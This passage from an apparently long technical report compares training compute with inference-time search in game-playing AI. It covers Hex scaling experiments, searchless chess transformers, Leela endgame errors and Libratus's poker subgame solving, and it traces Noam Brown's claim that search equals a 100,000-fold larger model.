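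In chess, raw networks have come further. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a network from the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, as playing at grandmaster level with its policy alone. In the paper's own test against a human, BT4 won 5–0 against a player rated above 2,100, which falls well short of proving grandmaster strength. Many ratings of such networks come from online games, where ratings run higher than in tournament chess. *Beyond Search-Imitation* notes that nobody has tested the searchless networks it reviews at classical time limits, which give human players hours to think.

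## Hex and chess: how much extra training replaces search

The Go comparisons keep a network fixed and add search. A developer could instead use the computation for more training, so it matters how much training gives the same strength as a given amount of search. Jones measured this in Hex by training many networks with AlphaZero's method and varying the amounts of training and search. Chess shows how far training can go without any search.

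### Two hundred Hex networks

Jones trained about 200 models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and he saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other, half with each colour, for a total of about 700 million games. Training took only about 500 GPU-hours, because small networks are enough for Hex. One GPU could train a network to play perfectly on the 9×9 board in just under three hours.

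In training and in the main tests, every model searched a tree of 64 positions per move. The rating of the best models rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

rating = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · n − 4,400

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, n is the width of the board, and a rating of 0 means perfect play. The line starts where models first play better than random and stops at a rating of 0. Ten times the training compute adds about 500 Elo points. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven, since 10^(430/510) ≈ 7.

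Hex ratings could be misleading if strength in the game were not transitive. To check this, Jones also rated each model using only its games against a single top model. The results were noisier but had the same form, with a slope of 600 points instead of 510.

### The exchange rate in Hex

As Jones increased the size of the search tree used during play from 1 to 512 positions, the rating of each 9×9 snapshot rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off.

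He also worked out the smallest amounts of training and search compute that together reached a given rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the search tree had shrunk to a single position.

On the 9×9 board, the fitted line gives a rating of about −620 for a model trained with 10^15 operations and searching 64 positions, so the model would score about 3% against a perfect player. Training with 10^16 operations raises the rating to −110, or about 35%. Alternatively, a developer could use the better-trained model to keep the rating at −620 with a tree 15 times smaller, about 4 positions, if the network stays the same size. Reaching −110 without more training would require a tree of 960 positions, which is larger than any in the experiment, and the snapshot's S-curve might level off first.

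The extra training takes far more computation than the search it replaces on any one move. A network that Jones found large enough for perfect 9×9 play needs about 500,000 operations per position. Searching 4 positions instead of 64 therefore saves about 30 million operations per move, while the extra training takes 9 × 10^15. The training reduces total computation only after 300 million moves, or more than seven million games. Search is thus a far more efficient way to gain strength for a program that plays a few games, though training can be more efficient for one that plays constantly.

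Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. This accounts well for the difference in absolute compute, but it doesn't explain why the rate at which one replaces the other stays constant over such a wide range, or why the factor is 15.

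Jones also observes that in Hex, a model with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same happens in a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other 10, the highest of the 30 is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins two times in three. Jones suggests that Hex might work like this, with more compute giving a player a larger pool of strategies to choose from, but he calls the match serendipity for now. The fit is also loose, since the toy game implies 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute and the Hex data gave 500 to 600.

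### Other board games and the shape of the curve

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of five in a row in which each turn ends with the rotation of a quarter of the board. They trained every network size six times and used 300 simulations per move throughout. They express their result as a power law:

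expected score of A = 1 / (1 + (C_B/C_A)^α)

C_A and C_B are the two players' training compute. Multiplying the exponent α by 400 gives the Elo gain per tenfold increase.

| Game | Exponent α | Elo gain from 10 times the training compute | Score against a player with half the training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 70% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
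| Oware | 0.37 | 150 | 56% |

The figure for Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, is unreliable because the largest networks failed to train properly. In Connect Four and Pentago, the straight line continued until the models approached perfect play. Extra training compute was worth less than half as much in these two games as in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but they suggest the cause may be the games themselves or the networks, since they varied only network width while Jones also varied depth.

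They also tested how best to divide a fixed amount of computation per move between network size and search. Fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes played each other, and each searched as much as the budget allowed, so the smallest could run up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest. Larger networks still did better, until they were so large that the budget allowed too few simulations. A larger budget raised this size limit. A better evaluation of each position therefore often helped more than a larger search tree. However, the comparison ignores the computation used for training, which is greater for large networks.

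The S-curve in Hex raises the question of whether a developer could predict from small searches how much large ones will add. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted one of the Hex snapshots with a curve made of power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend it reads

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where y is the rating, x the search compute, a the limit that the curve approaches, d the place where it bends and f how gradual the bend is. They fitted the curve to the smaller trees, and it correctly predicted the ratings with larger ones. But this is a single snapshot and a very flexible formula. The method also needs data from near or beyond the bend. In a test on four-digit addition, where the bend came at about 415 training examples, Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only once they had results from at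 least 720. A developer who has tried only small searches therefore can't rely on such a fit to find out where the gains will level off.

### Chess networks that play without search

In chess, several groups have tried to replace search entirely with training. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind paper first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes a transformer with 270 million parameters trained to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one processor about 24 years. To play, the program uses the network to estimate the winning chances of each legal move and picks the highest, without examining the opponent's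 possible replies.

The program reached a rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Humans tend to resign lost positions that the program might have failed to win, the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable, and other programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* uses "master" rather than "grandmaster" for such networks, which seems right given the rating against other programs.

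The network also had some help. Its only input is the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and produce a draw, and the team added a rule to handle this. In completely won positions, it rated many moves at nearly 100% and sometimes switched between them without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore used Stockfish to confirm the scores and choose a move. Stockfish searches, so the program relied partly on search in these positions.

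Even with 270 million parameters, the network was weaker than Stockfish with the settings that had produced its training data. In a tournament among the programs, the network rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711. Smaller versions with 9 million and 136 million parameters rated 2,025 and 2,259. From the smallest version to the largest, the rating rose by about 185 Elo points per tenfold increase in size. At this rate, a network would have to be about 170 times larger to match Stockfish. The real factor could be much higher, since doubling the size from 136 to 270 million added only 40 points. In a later comparison, *CHSM8* (2026) rates the 136-million version above the larger one. Such extrapolations are fragile, and the same caution applies to the poker figure of 100,000.

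Better designs have helped more than larger networks. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network for Leela Chess Zero that takes better account of how squares relate on a chessboard. It surpassed the DeepMind network with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved on it with a smaller network called Leela-CF. The table shows ratings from these papers, all on a scale where the DeepMind network is rated 2,299.

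| Network | Move with the highest policy probability | Best value estimate over all legal moves | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, older network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | – | 2,299 | – |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 243 million parameters | 2,347 | 2,385 | – |
| Leela-CF, 191 million parameters | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

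The first two rows include the one-move lookahead that the AlphaGo tournaments lacked. This lookahead added 215 of the 693 points between the raw policy and the full search for AlphaZero, and 126 of 566 for Leela. Most of the gain from search therefore came from looking more than one move ahead, not just from using the value estimate.

The table also shows training replacing search. Leela-CF with one evaluation per legal move is level with AlphaZero running 400 simulations, and it uses about 150 billion operations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 700 billion or so. With its policy alone, it uses only 7.6 billion and loses less than 100 points. But it learned from games in which another Leela network had searched 600 positions for every move, much as the DeepMind network learned from Stockfish. The table therefore doesn't show that a program could reach this level without any search, even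 in training.

Sometimes a network's judgement is better than a very deep search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself, and its evaluation took over 100 moves to fall to a realistic level. Monroe and Chalmers' network, without any search, gave a draw a probability of 76% and put 93% on the only move that held it. Searching deeper helps little in a fortress, because nothing changes within the depth that the search can reach.

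### What search still adds in chess

A stronger network's advantage shrinks when it is used in a full engine with search. Leela-CF's policy was rated 278 points higher than the policy of an older convolutional network of about the same size, but Monroe and colleagues found that the advantage was just over 100 points with search. Search presumably corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes, and frequent draws also narrow the gap. The improvement still mattered, because Leela beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments with the new networks.

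*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a longer curve for a single chess network trained on a modest budget. The network was rated 1,658 with its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, which took just under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The gain of 1,593 points averages about 96 per doubling of simulations, but the last tenfold increase added only 137, or about 41 per doubling.

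Another 2026 model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from its own search, which took 30 times as long per move. In matches reported in *CHSM8*, three models that choose each move in one pass scored over 90% against ChessLFM without search and between 48% and 60% against it with search. So better training was worth about as much as this search, or slightly more. The best searchless networks easily beat the *CHSM8* models, however, and full engines are stronger still.

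### Endgame errors with and without search

Ratings show that search helps but not which mistakes it corrects. Chess endgames with few pieces make it possible to count mistakes exactly, because computers have worked out the result of every position with up to seven pieces. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, had Leela choose one move in each of more than 20 million four-piece positions where a wrong move could change the result. She counted an error whenever a move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. She used a strong network and a weak one from an early stage of training. Combining her counts for the six four-piece endgames gives these error rates:

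| Simulations per move | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 10.0% | 0.23% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.0035% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.0012% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% |

With 1,600 simulations, the strong network's errors fell from 47,581 to 89. Search removed a larger share of the strong network's errors than of the weak one's, probably because the strong network also evaluated the positions in the search tree more accurately.

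The weak network with 1,600 simulations still made more errors than the strong network without search, so training helped more than search in this range. The result varied between endgames, though. With a queen against a rook, 400 simulations were enough for the weak network to make fewer errors than the strong network without search. With a rook against a pawn, the weak network still made almost three times as many errors as the strong one, even with 1,600 simulations.

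Haque also sorted the positions by how many moves the win or loss would take. The raw policy made more errors at lengths that few positions share, even when the win was short. With search, the errors no longer depended on how common a length was, and the remaining errors were mostly in positions where the win or loss was many moves away. This fits Jones's explanation for Hex, since rare positions get little training. The evidence is indirect, because Haque counted how common the positions are among all possible endgames, not in Leela's training games.

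Search occasionally spoils a correct move. In one ending with a pawn on each side, the policy gave 35.6% to a pawn move that wins and 34.8% to a king move that only draws. The value estimate was higher for the king move, and as visits accumulated it outweighed the policy. The program then chose the king move until about 2,700 simulations, when the search had looked far enough ahead to find the pawn move's win. In a five-piece position, the search switched from a winning move to a drawing one after 36 simulations and did not find a win again until it had run more than 80,000. More search can therefore make a particular decision worse, even when it improves play on average. If the value estimates after a move are consistently wrong, they mislead the search until it looks beyond the positions they misjudge.

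### Why there is no single exchange rate

In both Hex and chess, training and search can replace each other, but the ratio varies, partly with the game, as the difference between Hex and Connect Four shows. The 10-to-15 ratio comes from one board size in Hex, with small networks and at most 512 positions of search, so it would be unwise to apply it to chess, let alone to tasks outside games.

Playing strength also depends on the quality of the network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* tested a much smaller network that had learned to imitate the full one. The small network was rated 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, while the full network reached about 3,114 with only 10,000. Another tenfold increase in simulations would probably not have closed the gap, since the previous one had added only 176 points and the gains were shrinking for both networks.

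The amount of extra training needed to replace search also changes as play approaches perfection, because neither can improve play much at that point. In three-piece endgames, Haque found that the strong network's raw policy made 5 errors in 54,031 positions, and that search with 400 simulations removed all five.

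## Libratus: solving the rest of the poker hand while playing it

A chess or Go program can search forward using only the current position on the board. A poker program must also account for earlier bets, because they are evidence about the opponent's cards. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that it computed in advance. During play, it searches for a better strategy for the rest of the hand. In January 2017 it became the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em.

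The best evidence of what the search added comes from tests in which Brown and Sandholm ran the same blueprint with and without search against an earlier program. The match is weaker evidence of this, because much else had changed since Claudico, a previous program from the same team, lost to professionals in 2015.

### A simplified game and its blueprint

Libratus played a version of the game that gives both players $20,000 at the start of each hand and lets them bet in whole dollars. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), put its size at 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to visit them all. Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has only about 10^13, and researchers essentially solved it in 2015.

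Libratus therefore computed its blueprint for an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar situations as one. The abstraction keeps only a few of the nearly 20,000 possible bets, so a bet of $101 might count as $100. It keeps every hand separate in the first two betting rounds, but sorts the 55 million possibilities in the third round into 2.5 million groups of similar hands, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. A fourth-round group holds about 1,900 possibilities on average and may include both a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, although the difference can decide a hand. The resulting game has about 10^12 decision points.

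To solve the smaller game, Libratus played it against itself using a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). For each action at each decision point, CFR keeps a running total called regret, which records how much better that action would have done than the strategy in use:

new regret = old regret + result of the action − average result of the current strategy

Under the most common rule, the player chooses each action in the next game with probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret. Suppose a player has already put in $60 and faces a bet. The results below are invented.

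| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in game 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Result in game 1 | −60 | +30 | +60 |
| Regret after game 1 | −70 | +20 | +50 |
| Probability in game 2 | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| Result in game 2 | −60 | +35 | −35 |
| Regret after game 2 | −115 | +70 | +30 |
| Probability in game 3 | 0% | 70% | 30% |

In the first game the strategy earns $10 on average, so the regret for raising rises by 60 − 10 = 50 and the regret for folding falls by 70. The player then mostly raises. In the second game the opponent has a better hand, the strategy loses $15 on average, and the regret for calling rises by 35 + 15 = 50. The probabilities can keep swinging for a long time, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy over all the games approaches a Nash equilibrium. For Libratus, this produced an approximate equilibrium of the abstraction, which a good opponent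 might still exploit in the real game.

Libratus also saved time by usually skipping actions with very negative regret, such as raising with a hopeless hand. This made the computation about three times faster, so the team could solve a more detailed abstraction.

### Coin Toss

Once a hand is under way, the program could in principle drop the abstraction and solve the remaining game, called a subgame, in full detail. In poker, a subgame includes every combination of hidden cards the players might hold. Brown and Sandholm use a simple game called Coin Toss to show why a program can't solve a subgame in isolation.

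Two players play a game with a fair coin, and only the first player sees how it lands. She can choose "Sell", which earns her $0.50 if the coin is heads and costs her $0.50 if it is tails, or "Play". If she chooses "Play", the second player guesses how the coin landed. She loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

Let p be the probability that he guesses heads. By playing, she earns on average

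- with heads: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- with tails: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.25 these come to +$0.50 and −$0.50, the same as selling pays. She then gains nothing by playing instead of selling, and averages zero over the whole game. He can't get her average below zero, because she can guarantee that much by always selling. If he always guessed heads, she would sell every head, play every tail and average $0.75, compared with $0.25 if he always guessed tails.

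If we swap the selling prices, so that tails earns $0.50 and heads costs $0.50, the same calculation gives p = 0.75. His best strategy has reversed, although nothing after "Play" has changed. A program that examined only the "Play" subgame could not tell whether to guess heads 25% or 75% of the time. Similarly, how often a poker player should call a large bet late in a hand depends on what the opponent could have earned by betting differently earlier.

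### Unsafe and safe solving

The simplest remedy, called unsafe solving, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, work out the probability of each hidden hand, and solve the subgame with those probabilities. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the first player's blueprint strategy is to choose "Play" 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. After "Play", the coin is therefore heads with a probability of 0.75/1.25, or 60%, and the solver's strategy for the second player is to guess heads every time. A real opponent can respond by choosing "Play" only with tails.

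Safe solving removes this assumption by giving the opponent a choice at the start of the subgame. After seeing her hand, she can enter the subgame or take a payoff equal to what that hand would earn against the blueprint. The program searches for a strategy that makes entering no better for her than taking the payoff, whichever hand she has. Such a strategy always exists because the program could keep its blueprint.

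In the example, the second player's blueprint guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays the first player $1. If the first player plays, she therefore earns an average of $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. These are the alternative payoffs. A method called Maxmargin chooses a new strategy for the second player that makes the smallest reduction in these payoffs as large as possible. If he guesses heads with probability p and tails otherwise, the reduction is 0 − (1 − 2p) for heads and 0.50 − (2p − 1) for tails. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 0.625, where both are $0.25.

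This is better than the blueprint but still far from the best strategy, because the alternative payoffs are calculated from the blueprint and include its mistakes. Libratus instead uses estimates of what the opponent would earn with each possible hand against the best strategy available in the subgame. In Coin Toss the correct values are +$0.50 and −$0.50, and with these Maxmargin finds the optimal p = 0.25.

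| Second player's strategy | Guesses heads | Guesses tails | Forfeits | Most the first player can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0% | 0% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin with blueprint payoffs | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with correct values | 25% | 75% | 0% | $0 |

Since she averages zero at equilibrium, the last column is also the exploitability of each strategy.

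Unsafe solving often works well in practice, but it can fail badly. In one simplified form of hold'em with two betting rounds, Brown and Sandholm found that it raised exploitability from 41 mbb/h to 397, while safe solving reduced it to 10. In a three-round game, unsafe solving reduced exploitability from 346 to 79, and safe solving reduced it to 73. Unsafe solving did better than safe solving in a smaller two-round game. Libratus used unsafe solving once per hand, on first reaching the third betting round, partly because unsafe solving needs less information from the blueprint. After that, it used safe solving.

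### How errors in the estimates matter

Using estimates gives up the guarantee that the new strategy is at least as good as the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm prove a different guarantee. Let σ\* be the least exploitable strategy the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames, and suppose that every estimate is within Δ of what the opponent's hand would really earn against σ\*. Then Maxmargin solving gives

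exploitability of the new strategy ≤ exploitability of σ\* + 2Δ

The factor of two comes from two possible errors. If the program played σ\*, no hand would earn the opponent more than its estimate plus Δ. Maxmargin finds a strategy that does at least as well by this measure, so the same limit applies. The estimate may be too high by as much as Δ, so a hand can earn at most 2Δ more than it would against σ\*.

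If the estimates in Coin Toss are +$0.60 and −$0.60, each wrong by $0.10, Maxmargin sets p = 0.20. The first player then earns $0.60 by playing heads and loses $0.50 by selling tails, for an average of $0.05, which is within the limit of $0.20.

The theorem is useful only if the estimates are good, but even a crude blueprint can supply good ones. In the shortened hold'em that Brown and Sandholm solved, an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game gave an estimate that the second seat wins 35 mbb/h at equilibrium, close to the true figure of 37. Yet the strategy it produced for the first seat could lose 112 mbb/h to a strong enough opponent. A crude abstraction can therefore provide roughly accurate values for search to use, even when the strategy it produces is weak.

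Libratus also accounts for the opponent's earlier mistakes. An opponent dealt a two and a seven of different suits should normally fold at once, so she would lose money by staying in long enough to reach a late subgame. Libratus raises the alternative payoff for such hands by the size of the mistake, which lets it concentrate on defending against the hands she is more likely to have.

### Bets outside the abstraction

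Opponents may also bet amounts that the blueprint doesn't include. Older programs rounded such a bet to a nearby size and responded to that. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, describes how Claudico, which he helped to build, did this. For a bet of x times the pot that fell between two known sizes A and B, it chose the smaller size A with probability

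f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

If an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest known actions were checking (A = 0) and betting a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25), then x = 0.2 and f = 1/6, so Claudico treated the bet as a check one time in six.

Such errors accumulate because the program then works from the wrong pot size. In one hand, Claudico held an ace and a four and folded to a raise after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It needed about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call and had about 33% against the opponent's actual hand. But it had rounded the raise down and was using a strategy stored for a situation in which it had put in only about 7,000.

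Libratus avoids this in the later rounds by solving a new subgame that includes the opponent's exact bet. The alternative payoff for each of her hands is now the most she could have earned with that hand by making a bet in the abstraction, so she gains nothing by choosing an unusual size. If she makes another unexpected bet, the program repeats the process inside the subgame it just solved. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving.

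They tested it in a small game with three bet sizes by leaving the middle one, three quarters of the pot, out of the program's abstraction. With rounding, exploitability was 1,465 mbb/h, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand in ordinary hold'em. Nested safe solving reduced it to 119 mbb/h. These figures assume an opponent who takes full advantage of the missing bet, so an ordinary opponent would probably win less.

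Libratus usually follows the blueprint for the first two betting rounds. Its abstraction includes many bet sizes there, but it still rounds bets that aren't among them. From the third round on, it solves the rest of the hand, and solves it again after every bet by the opponent. It considers every possible hand of cards separately. Unlike DeepStack and the later program Pluribus, it computes to the end of the hand, so it needs no value estimate at a depth limit. It also changes its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand so that opponents can't get used to them.

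### The same blueprint with and without search

Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed | +18 ± 21 |
| Search, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knows | +59 ± 28 |
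| Search as in the 2017 match | +63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was about as strong as the previous champion. Search improved its result by 71 mbb/h, with a combined margin of about ±32. The second row shows a stricter baseline, a version that avoids actions to which the blueprint gives very low probability in the last two betting rounds, since these are often left over from an unfinished computation. Search improved on that version by 45 ± 35 mbb/h. Even this gain is large for the field. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24 mbb/h, and professionals aim to win about 50.

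The third row shows that search helped Libratus almost as much when it bet only amounts that Baby Tartanian8 recognizes. Baby Tartanian8's rounding of unfamiliar bets was therefore not the main reason Libratus won.

These tests probably understate how much search helps against good human players. Baby Tartanian8 plays a fixed strategy, whereas professionals look for weaknesses in their opponent's play. For example, removing unlikely actions improved the blueprint's result against Baby Tartanian8, but Brown and Sandholm warn that it makes a program more predictable and so easier to exploit.

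### The matches of 2015 and 2017

Libratus played Dong Kim, Jason Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou at a casino in Pittsburgh, for 120,000 hands over 20 days. The players split $200,000 according to their results. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's final winning margin as $1,766,250 in chips. With a big blind of $100, that is 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a margin of error of roughly ±80 mbb/h. All four players lost, and Card Player lists their losses as ranging from 880,097 chips for Les to 85,649 for Kim. If each played 30,000 hands, Kim lost only 29 mbb/h, which could easily be chance.

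Claudico had played 80,000 hands against Kim, Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk in April and May 2015. It lost 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Spice and Watts (2015) call this a "statistical tie" in the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. Ganzfried calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

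The two results are almost 24 big blinds per 100 hands apart, but search can't explain the whole difference. One reason is that Claudico also searched, so the two matches compare a little search with much more and better search. Claudico solved the last betting round during play, with a method that *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) classes as unsafe, and Polk told Ganzfried that he considered this the strongest part of its game. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *LIFE is NOT Chess*, this part of Claudico ran on an ordinary server, while Libratus used 50 supercomputer nodes for each game.

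The blueprint was also new. Communications of the ACM reports that the team scrapped Claudico and started again, and that Sandholm credited better algorithms for the blueprint, for search and for repairing weaknesses between sessions. Only two of the professionals played in both matches, and the 2015 result is imprecise. Search added 45 to 71 mbb/h against Baby Tartanian8, less than a third of the 239 mbb/h difference between the two matches. The rest did not necessarily come from the blueprint, since search may have helped more against people who were looking for weaknesses.

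### What the core hours count

Published figures for the computation behind Libratus range from 3 million to 25 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour). The fullest account is by Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus* (2017), who give a total of about 25 million:

| Purpose | Million core hours |
|---|---|
| Experiments and evaluation | 13 |
| Abstraction and blueprint | 6 |
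| Subgame solving | 3 |
| Improvements between sessions | 3 |

The other figures seem to count parts of this total. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017) gives 15 million, but it appeared during the match and says that the program would use more. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* (2017), published the day after the match ended, gives 19 million for calculating the strategy, which is the sum of the first two rows. Brown later gave 3 million for training. That may be half the 6 million for the blueprint, because the program used only 14 of each node's 28 cores.

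Sandholm compared Libratus's 15 million core hours with 2 to 3 million for Claudico, but this probably exaggerates how much the blueprint computation grew. Ganzfried writes that Claudico's equilibrium computation ran on 961 cores for several months, and three to four months would use 2.1 to 2.8 million core hours. Sandholm's figure for Claudico therefore seems to cover little besides the blueprint. Libratus's blueprint took 6 million core hours, two to three times as many, on a newer supercomputer and with a faster algorithm.

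Libratus shows that search can greatly improve a fixed strategy, but its search required a lot of computation. If all 3 million core hours for subgame solving went into the match, each hand took about 25 core hours, and playing 240,000 hands would take as much computation as creating the blueprint. In Hex, by comparison, searching for a single move took almost no computation relative to training.

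### Changes between sessions

The blueprint changed during the match. Each night, Libratus's third module picked three bet sizes that the professionals had used often in the first betting round and that were far from any size in the abstraction. It computed a response to each, and by morning it had added the responses that were close enough to a solution. Chou told Carnegie Mellon University that whenever the players found a weakness, "the weakness disappears the next day".

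This module used opponents' bets to find gaps in the blueprint, then filled them with strategies meant to work against anyone. Brown and Sandholm stress that it did not try to exploit the habits of particular opponents. The added strategies are still new training rather than search, and the 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands include whatever they contributed. They may have mattered more as the match went on. According to the university, the professionals began to bet more aggressively early in the hand to avoid the late rounds, where search made Libratus strongest. This moved more of the contest into the rounds where Libratus still relied on its blueprint.

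## The claim that 20 seconds of search equals a poker model 100,000 times larger

Libratus's test matches show how much search improved one blueprint, but not how much larger the blueprint would have had to be to play as well without search. The best-known answer comes from Brown's TED talk *AI Won't Plateau*, recorded in October 2024. He said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

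The claim probably comes from experiments that Brown and Sandholm published in 2017. These show directly that adding search can help as much as using a blueprint with at least 100 times as much detail. The same data give a figure above 100,000 only if a trend continues far beyond the largest blueprint tested.

### Brown's account

According to the transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, Brown said that Claudico lost its 2015 match after training on almost a trillion hands over about three months. The program spent only about 10 milliseconds on each decision, however difficult, while the professionals sometimes thought for minutes. Brown wondered whether this difference explained the loss, so he ran experiments to measure the benefit of thinking time. The result was so surprising that he thought it was a bug. He had made his poker models 100 times larger in the first three years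 of his doctorate, and he soon realized that adding search would matter far more than that scaling.

The story is slightly simplified, since Claudico did search in the last betting round. Brown also didn't say which form of poker the experiments used, how he measured the improvement or what hardware the 20-second search ran on.

Other versions of the claim are vaguer. In *Noam Brown*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown said that the benefit of search "dwarfed" what he had gained by scaling up the precomputed strategy. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he expected "huge, huge gains" if someone found a general way to use extra computation at inference time, but he gave no number and called the methods used in poker and Go "relatively domain specific". The hosts' notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast with Brown, equate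 one unit of inference-time computation with 1,000 to 10,000 times more model size, but they don't define the unit or give a source. That range is 10 to 100 times lower than the figure in the TED talk.

### Tracing the number

The best clue to the claim's origin is in *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), the slides for a Stanford lecture. A slide on the importance of planning in poker has the caption "Scaling in a medium-sized poker game" and cites the 2017 paper on subgame solving. The dates fit Brown's story, because he and Sandholm first posted a version of that paper in 2016, between the two matches against professionals.

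Any link between the claim and particular results in the paper is still a reconstruction, because the slide cites the paper as a whole and neither the 20 seconds nor the factor of 100,000 appears in the paper. But three of the paper's tables give results with and without search for blueprints of different sizes, which is the comparison needed to support the claim. Slides for Brown's talk on his thesis also plot search in a "medium-sized game", but that plot can't be the source, because it varies a search setting and keeps the blueprint the same.

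### The three tables

Brown and Sandholm used shortened forms of no-limit hold'em, small enough for a computer to find the best possible opponent and so measure exploitability exactly. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round, with three public cards (the flop) dealt. They tested a small and a large version of it, which differ in the bets they allow. Turn hold'em adds a fourth public card (the turn) and a third betting round.

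The blueprints group similar hands only in the last of these rounds. For each sequence of bets, a player can face 1,286,792 combinations of private and public cards on the flop and 55,190,538 on the turn. The blueprints sort them into 200 to 30,000 groups, called buckets. With 200 buckets on the turn, an average bucket holds about 276,000 combinations, and the program must play them all the same way.

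The table below gives exploitability in mbb/h. The search column uses a single variant of subgame solving, the one that did best overall.

| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | Blueprint with search | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.69 | 9.56 | 9.3 |
| | 2,000 | 37.37 | 4.92 | 7.6 |
| | 30,000 | 9.13 | 1.73 | 5.3 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.13 | 5.8 |
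| | 2,000 | 165.2 | 37.22 | 4.4 |
| | 30,000 | 41.41 | 8.78 | 4.7 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 | 6.0 |
| | 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.24 | 5.6 |
| | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.68 | 4.9 |

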